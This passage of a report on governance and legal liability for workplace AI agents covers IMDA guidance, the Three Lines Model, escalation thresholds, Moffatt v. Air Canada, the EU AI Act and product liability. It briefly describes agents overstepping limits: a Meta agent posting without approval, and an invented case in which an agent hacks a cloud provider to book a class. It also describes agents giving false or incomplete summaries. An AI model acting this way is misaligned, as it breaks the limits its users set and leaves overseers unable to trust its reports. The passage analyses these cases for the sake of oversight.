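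IMDA then suggests how to divide the duties within the organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may do, which data they may use and how problems get escalated. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity staff set minimum protections and try to break into the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the rules, attend training and report problems promptly. If an outside company supplies the agent, the contract should cover matters such as security and performance, and the organisation should check that the product keeps adequate logs.

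IMDA recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions before an agent takes them. Its examples of irreversible actions include deleting data, making payments and sending communications. The Meta agent's forum post would arguably have needed approval under this rule, because deleting a post does not help once somebody has acted on it. IMDA also recommends testing whether an agent stops for approval when it should. Meta could have run that test before giving the agent access to the forum.

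After deployment, the organisation should set alerts for events such as attempts to open files without permission. Staff can review minor alerts at a scheduled time, but a serious one may require halting the agent until a person has looked at it. For catastrophic failures, IMDA recommends shutting the agent down and having a fallback ready. It also tells organisations to audit whether human oversight still works, since fatigue and automation bias can weaken it.

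The guidelines cover agents' actions much better than their omissions. IMDA's five types of harm are erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to other systems. An incomplete summary could count as an erroneous action, but an alert triggered by unusual behaviour would not detect that an agent had skipped one insolvency notice. IMDA also gives an example in which an agent has less room for error when executing financial transactions than when summarising internal meetings. A company that applied this comparison too literally would rate the supplier summary as low-risk, even though advance payments depend on it. It would do better to base the rating on the most expensive decision that depends on the agent's output.

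IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs, which is sensible for a busy reviewer. But if the agent writes the request, it may leave out the fact that would have made the reviewer say no, so the reviewer also needs a link to the underlying material.

### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model is an older way to divide such duties and is not specific to AI. It comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The IIA's 2020 paper distinguishes the roles of operating managers (the first line), risk and compliance specialists (the second) and internal audit (the third). The board oversees all three.

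Operating managers run the work and remain responsible for its risks, even when the company has a large risk department. Risk and compliance specialists provide expertise, monitor the work and challenge the managers' decisions. They are part of management, so they are never fully independent of it. Internal auditors are independent of management and report to the board on whether everyone else's controls work. To protect that independence, they don't make management decisions or assess work they are, or recently were, responsible for.

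The IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a new version on 8 July 2026 (*Statements of Position*). It is aimed mainly at boards and repeats that a head of internal audit who takes on risk-management duties needs safeguards to stay independent. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, describes the core structure as unchanged.

Norman Marks, a specialist in risk and governance, is less impressed with the model in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*. He thinks the definition of the second line is now so broad that it could include the finance department and even senior managers. Information security is especially hard to classify because it runs some controls and advises on others. Marks also doubts that the model would change any decision a board makes.

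His criticism applies to AI agents too. An IT department may control which folders an agent can open and also advise procurement on whether the agent is safe. Calling IT "first line" or "second line" does not settle who must notice when the agent loses access to a folder. The model is still useful for separating the people who depend on an agent from those who test it, but a company has to assign each duty by name.

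### Dividing the duties for the supplier agent

The table below applies both sets of guidance to the supplier example. The choice of departments is only one reasonable arrangement.

| Duty | Who has it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Own the agent and answer for its results | Head of procurement | A budget for reviews and the authority to change or withdraw the agent |
| Check each warning the agent raises | A procurement analyst who did not write the agent's instructions | A link to every source, and time to read it |
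| Control the agent's access to files | IT | A duty to tell procurement about every change or failed connection |
| Sample the documents the agent left out | Risk and compliance staff | Direct access to the files, without going through the agent |
| Test whether all these checks happen | Internal audit | The records, and a direct route to the board |
| Pause the agent | The analyst, IT or risk staff, without asking first | A way to switch it off and a manual procedure to use meanwhile |
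| Restart the agent | Head of procurement, once risk staff agree | An explanation of what went wrong |

More people can pause the agent than restart it because an unnecessary pause does less harm than leaving a faulty agent running. With an unnecessary pause, the procurement team spends a morning reading files themselves, but a faulty agent could cost them an advance payment.

Risk and compliance staff should take the samples because procurement has a reason to want good results, since missed warnings would force it to do more checking or give up the agent. Mims notes that specialists should keep enough distance from operating managers to spot patterns. A run of missed notices from one kind of scanned letter would be such a pattern. Internal audit would be a poor choice for the weekly sample because it would then have to judge its own work.

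This arrangement would have given the manufacturer a decent chance of catching the false report of a loan default in week one, because the analyst would have looked for a source and found none. It would have helped less with the insolvency notice in week two, which a small random sample would almost certainly have missed, so the register search before each large payment is still necessary. But if the agent had failed to open the folder, IT would have had a duty to report it.

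A manufacturer with 140 suppliers may have neither a risk department nor internal auditors. The IIA accepts that not every organisation needs internal audit, and its 2020 paper allows managers to combine operating and risk roles. A small company could have someone in finance take the samples and ask an outside accountant to look at the records once a year. The person who set up the agent should not be the only one who tests it.

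### When to escalate

The analyst also needs a rule for when to send a payment to someone with more authority or expertise. A simple rule compares the cost of a review with the loss it can be expected to prevent:

escalate if *p × L × r > c*

Here *p* is the chance of a problem, *L* is the loss it would cause, *r* is the chance that a review would prevent the loss, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose the manufacturer is about to pay a supplier £50,000 in advance. There is a 2% chance that the supplier will fail before it delivers, and a review has a 60% chance of preventing the loss. The expected saving is 2% × £50,000 × 60% = £600, which is more than the £80 cost of the review, so the analyst should escalate.

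The rule depends heavily on the 2%, which is also the figure the company is least likely to know. If the other numbers stay the same, the review is worth its cost when the chance of a problem is above 80 ÷ 30,000, or about 0.27%. If somebody enters 0.2% instead of 2%, the expected saving falls to £60, and under the rule the company would not escalate. The results over 100 such payments would be as follows.

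| Estimated chance | True chance | Decision | Spent on reviews | Expected loss that reviews would avert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Escalate | £8,000 | £60,000, averted |
| 0.2% | 2% | Do not escalate | £0 | £60,000, not averted |
| 2% | 0.2% | Escalate | £8,000 | £6,000, averted |

An estimate that is ten times too low leaves the company £52,000 worse off than if it had reviewed the payments, while one that is ten times too high costs it only £2,000. So when the estimate is doubtful, the company should lean towards escalating, as long as its reviewers have time. If they become so overloaded that a review has only a 5% chance of averting the loss, the expected saving at a 2% risk falls to £50, which is less than the £80 cost of the review even if the estimate is correct.

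Past payments may not give a reliable estimate of the risk. If one of the last 50 advance payments went wrong, the best estimate is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to nearly 11%. If none went wrong, an analyst might enter zero and never escalate anything, though 50 clean payments are still compatible with a risk of nearly 6%. An average can also mislead. If 95% of suppliers have a 0.1% chance of failing and the other 5% have a 38% chance, the average is still about 2%, so the rule would send every payment to a reviewer. Yet a review would save an average of only £30 for a low-risk supplier, compared with about £11,400 for a high-risk one.

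The rule fails if the agent supplies the estimate. An agent that has overlooked a supplier's insolvency notice will leave it out of the estimate, and so will report a low chance of failure when someone needs to intervene.

One remedy is a minimum risk estimate that the agent cannot lower. If the manufacturer never enters less than 0.5%, a review is worthwhile for any advance payment above about £26,700 (£80 divided by 0.5% × 60%). The manufacturer can then require a review of every advance payment above that amount, regardless of the summary, so nobody has to do the arithmetic. The £20,000 limit suggested earlier for checking the insolvency register assumes a minimum risk of about 0.67%, if that check also costs £80 and works 60% of the time. Risk staff should set the minimum, because procurement has to pay for the reviews and would be tempted to choose a low one.

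By the same calculation, someone should probably have checked the change at Meta. If exposing user data would cost a company £1 million, an £80 check that works 60% of the time is worthwhile even if only one change in 7,500 would expose data. If a loss could threaten the company's survival, the company should require a review every time rather than decide by the average saving.

### Whether agents need new management

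MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* asked an international panel of academics and practitioners, assembled with BCG, to respond to the statement "Holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches." Of the panellists, 69% agreed or strongly agreed, and 25% disagreed.

Many of those who agreed thought existing methods rely too much on human judgement and speed. Jai Ganesh of the technology company Harman International argued that managers and employees have an unspoken understanding of when to escalate, while an agent needs explicit rules and thresholds. Shelley McKinley, the chief legal officer of the software platform GitHub, said that companies had not built their workflows for the speed and scale of AI and would have to redesign them so that people can trace decisions and intervene. Franziska Weindauer, who runs the German testing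 company TÜV AI.Lab, warned against going through a checklist once and considering the job done.

The opponents worried that calls for new methods would distract companies from holding people accountable. Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, pointed out that managers already delegate to people whose thinking they can't fully predict or control, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai said society already governs fast, complex and opaque systems such as aviation, nuclear power and algorithmic trading. He thought calls for new oversight are often a way to avoid naming one accountable person.

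Both camps want people to be accountable for what agents do, and some of their disagreement comes from the statement's wording. It refers to holding the AI accountable, which several panellists considered impossible, so a person could reject the statement and still want new controls.

Shah is right that a company should name someone first, and the Three Lines Model already provides the basic division of duties. But Ganesh has shown that naming someone is not enough. An experienced analyst might hesitate over a £50,000 payment because the supplier's finance director has stopped returning calls, even if no rule tells her to. An agent needs somebody to choose a threshold for it, and that person needs evidence for the number. Dias's comparison with staff also needs care, since some managers in the labelling experiment caught fewer errors when they thought an "AI employee" had written the document.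 An employee can be questioned about a summary and has a reputation to lose, so a manager who supervises an agent the same way will probably check too little.

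## What the law asks of the company that uses the agent and the company that built it

A company can divide the duties around its agent among its staff however it likes, but that division does not bind an outsider who loses money because of a false report. The law determines what the company owes that person and whether the company can pass the loss on to the employee who trusted the agent or to the developer. Most of these rules predate AI agents, and in the supplier example the manufacturer bears nearly all of the loss under them.

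### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline did not accept applications after travel, as it explained on a page the chatbot linked to. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

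In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the dispute as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Moffatt had proved all five. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

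Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because in effect it made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* gives "a separate legal entity" as the airline's own words, as many retellings do, but the phrase is Rivers's paraphrase. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (He seems to have made two slips of C$10 each, one in adding up the fares Moffatt paid and one in working out a reduced fare. By his own figures, the damages should have been C$20 higher.)

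### How far the ruling reaches into the workplace

This tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Hedley's message to fellow lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also defended itself poorly by relying on contract terms it did not supply, so a company with a clear disclaimer might do better.

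The reasoning still applies when a company passes an agent's false report to an outsider. If a salesperson asks an agent whether a component is safe for use with food and sends its wrong answer to a customer, the company can hardly blame the agent. But in the supplier example, the procurement manager got the false report from his own employer's agent, so the company has nobody to sue except perhaps the developer.

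The manufacturer would struggle to show reasonable reliance in a claim against the developer. Moffatt was a consumer with no reason to doubt the chatbot, but a business that buys an agent usually knows that language models make mistakes and has probably agreed by contract to check the agent's output.

A missed warning is hard to treat as misrepresentation, which normally requires a statement. Silence can count as misrepresentation if it makes something the company did say misleading, so a customer who received a summary headed "all supplier risks this week" would have a better case than one who received "some risks we noticed".

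### When an employee trusted an approved tool

In English-speaking countries, an employer is generally liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If the salesperson carelessly passed on the agent's answer, the customer can sue the employer.

A court can't put the agent in the employee's place, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. The court has to find that an employee was careless in trusting the agent, or that the company was careless in setting it up. Rivers took the second approach. Care usually matters less in contract law. If the manufacturer cancels the castings order without a valid reason, it breaks the contract even if its staff read the summary carefully.

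An employer held liable for an employee's mistake may be able to recover its loss from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover from a lorry driver who had carelessly injured his father, a colleague. The employer's insurer had brought the claim in the employer's name, and British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

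Germany has a more developed rule. Its Federal Labour Court divides losses between employer and employee according to how badly the employee was at fault. Since 1994 it has applied this rule to all work done for the employer, not only to dangerous jobs. The examples below are guesses at how a court might treat the procurement manager.

| Employee's fault | Who bears the loss | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
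| Slight negligence | The employer | He pays after a clean summary that he had little reason to doubt |
| Ordinary negligence | Both, in shares that depend on the circumstances | He forgets a required search of the insolvency register |
| Gross negligence | Usually the employee, though a court may reduce the sum if it is far out of proportion to his pay | He reads the insolvency administrator's letter and pays anyway |
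| Intent | The employee | He knows the supplier is insolvent and means to cause the loss |

When the employer and employee share a loss, the court considers factors such as the employee's pay, the risks of the job and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. The employer has to prove the employee's fault. A company that approved the agent, told staff to use it and left them no time to check would find it hard to prove that the manager was more at fault than the first row describes.

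The rule therefore gives the employee nearest the failure some financial protection from becoming what Elish called a moral crumple zone, since he does not pay for a failure he could not have prevented. It doesn't protect his reputation or his chances of promotion.

### Oversight duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Both have duties of human oversight, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

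In employment, that class covers systems used to recruit and select staff, make decisions on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance. It also covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. A provider can argue that a system in one of these fields does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people.

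The supplier agent is probably not high-risk, because it assesses companies. But if some of the 140 suppliers are sole traders, an agent that rates their credit might be assessing individuals. The classification depends on what the system is for and whose rights it could affect, so an agent could decide whether to make a £10 million payment and still not trigger any of the oversight duties.

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. The article also names automation bias and says overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for people's decisions. They must also be able to override or stop the system.

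The provider has to supply the system in a way that makes all this possible. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, criticises the uneven split between providers and deployers, and argues that the focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The awareness duty is also difficult to enforce, because a provider could put a warning on the screen and claim to have complied. But a warning would probably not have helped the NHS readers much when they missed cancers that their tool had not flagged, since they were already experienced professionals.

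The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out more concrete duties for deployers. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

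"Authority" and "support" are the most useful words here. A reviewer who cannot hold back a decision has no authority over it, and one who receives 300 items a day but has time for 48 arguably lacks support. IAPP warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight, when they need evidence about the people they assigned. Missed warnings can take more than six months to surface, so a careful deployer would keep logs for longer than the six-month minimum.

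None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the postponement covers the duties of both providers and deployers.

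One duty does apply to the supplier agent, because it covers AI systems in general. Companies originally had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The 2026 regulation softened this, so companies now have to take measures that help staff develop that understanding. A short course on automation bias might be enough to comply, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who has no time to read.

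### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act mainly provides for supervision and fines, so people who suffer a loss have to seek compensation under other laws. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives some of them a claim against the developer. EU member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and after a correction in May 2026 it covers products placed on the market after 8 December. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products. It may be unclear which date counts for an online agent that the developer keeps changing.

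A company can be liable under the directive without having been careless. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Software counts as a product even when the customer only rents it online. The developer counts as the manufacturer, as does a company that builds an agent for its own use.

Several provisions help people who can't see inside the software. Once a claim looks plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage, the court must also presume whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. It cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the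 injured person, or pay that person less because somebody else, such as a reviewer, was also at fault.

The directive helps victims of missed warnings. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court considers its failure to do so when deciding whether it was defective. This rule fits a hospital alarm that fails to sound, and perhaps an agent sold to detect safety faults, much better than a general-purpose summariser.

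But only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, for physical or medically recognised psychological injury, for damage to property unless they used it exclusively for work, and for lost data that they did not use for work. According to the directive's recitals, pure economic loss, which is money lost without any of these kinds of damage, does not by itself create liability.

| Loss | Claim against the developer under the directive? |
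|---|---|
| The manufacturer loses its advance payment | No. It is a company, and the loss is purely financial |
| A sole trader loses a similar payment | No. She is an individual, but the loss is purely financial |
| An agent corrupts the manufacturer's design files | No. It is a company, and it used the data for work |
| A maintenance agent leaves a fault out of its report, and a machine injures a worker | Possibly, if the worker can show that the agent was defective and caused the injury |

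Even the injured worker faces an obstacle, because information is not a product, according to the recitals. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. A developer could argue that an agent's report is information too. The worker could reply that the defect is in the software that failed to report the fault, not in the text of the report. The worker's argument seems stronger, since software that loses warnings is not working properly, but courts have not settled the point.

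The limits make sense for a law meant to protect people's health and property. Businesses can insure themselves and negotiate contracts, and the directive does not affect any contractual claims they have. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a directive to help claimants prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. So for most business losses, the contract with the vendor and national law determine what the developer owes.

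### California removes one defence

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's federation of labour unions supported the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*.

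Unlike the European directive, AB 316 applies to claims by companies and does not limit the kinds of harm, but it gives nobody a new right to sue. If the castings supplier sued the manufacturer in California over the cancelled order, the manufacturer could not defend itself by saying the agent had invented the default on its own. The manufacturer could still argue that the developer was responsible for part of the loss, or that the supplier would have lost the order anyway.

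The law also lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. A company can't defend itself by saying that the AI did it, but it may still argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do, which is close to the gap that Matthias described. How much AB 316 changes in practice depends on how often courts accept that argument.

### What vendors promise

Contracts for business AI services usually give the customer little recourse when the output is wrong. The vendor typically states that output may be wrong and that the customer must check it before use. It also gives no guarantee of accuracy, excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, and caps its total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Some large developers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, but a comparable promise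 about accuracy is rare.

Suppose the manufacturer pays £1,000 a month for its agent and loses a £50,000 advance payment because the agent's summary left out the insolvency notice. A cap of 12 months' fees would limit its claim to £12,000, or 24% of the loss. To recover even that, it would have to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult if the vendor never promised a complete summary.

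Courts do not enforce every term that excludes a vendor's liability. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many exclusions in a company's standard terms to be reasonable, and Singapore has the same law. A judge may still find it reasonable for a vendor charging £1,000 a month to exclude liability for payments whose size it does not know. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a manufacturer with 140 suppliers will probably have to accept the vendor's terms or choose another vendor.

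### Whether developers should carry more of the loss

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) comes from the Singapore agency behind the governance framework for agents. It summarises discussions among more than 20 people, mostly lawyers, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Rahmat Lim's *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026) notes that the IMDA paper makes no specific policy recommendations. A majority of the group thought that existing contract and negligence law could handle many cases, but they expected claimants to find it very hard to prove what went wrong.

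The group tested the law on an invented case. Alice tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight, and to ask her before doing anything sensitive. The file with her details is unavailable during maintenance at her cloud provider, so the agent hacks the provider's servers and exposes other customers' data. According to its recorded reasoning, it would normally have asked Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. The victims might get nothing under negligence law, because everyone involved may have taken reasonable care.

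Foreseeability is less of an obstacle for an office agent than in Alice's case, where hacking is so far from booking a class. Some of the group pointed out that negligence law generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. It would be enough that the manufacturer could have foreseen that a false report might lose a supplier its order.

One argument for placing more liability on developers is that they choose the training data and run the safety tests, and nobody further down the chain can change the model's basic behaviour. Developers also hold most of the evidence. And if each company in the chain can disclaim responsibility, the loss falls on whoever has the least bargaining power. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would spare victims a technical dispute over which company caused the error, and would encourage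 developers to sell agents for narrower uses with better safeguards.

But a developer knows little about how its customers use the agent. The manufacturer knows that advance payments depend on the summary, and it chose the task, the folders and the reviewer. Some members of the group also feared that open-ended liability would keep companies out of useful markets.

Strict liability still gives companies a reason to test their agents, because a careful company has fewer payouts to make. If a developer's agent causes 20 losses a year of £50,000 each and better testing would prevent half of them, testing saves the developer £500,000 a year in payouts. Opponents of strict liability also raise moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays. The Business Times article, by the chief technology officer of Singapore's government technology agency, wrongly claims that the incentive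 to test disappears if careful and careless companies owe the same payout.

The argument is much stronger for deployers. If the manufacturer could recover every lost advance payment from the developer, it would have little reason to spend £80 checking a supplier before paying. The developer can't make that check, because it doesn't know that a payment is due. Deployers should therefore bear losses they could have avoided at little cost.

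Some errors are much easier for the developer to find than for its customers. Suppose an update makes the agent skip scanned letters. The developer could discover this by running one test on 59 old notices, whereas 1,000 customers would each have to run the same test, and most would not know that anything had changed. The law could reasonably make developers pay for failures like this, at least when they had not warned customers of the change, and stop them from excluding that liability in their standard terms.

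IMDA's group considered several compromises, including strict liability only for high-risk uses, a cap on liability, and a rule that helps only consumers. The consumer-only rule would give businesses roughly the same protection as the European directive does. That is acceptable for a bank whose lawyers can negotiate with the developer, but a small manufacturer has little more bargaining power than a consumer. It would do better under the legal presumptions and record-keeping duties the group also suggested, which would at least help it find out why the notice was missing.
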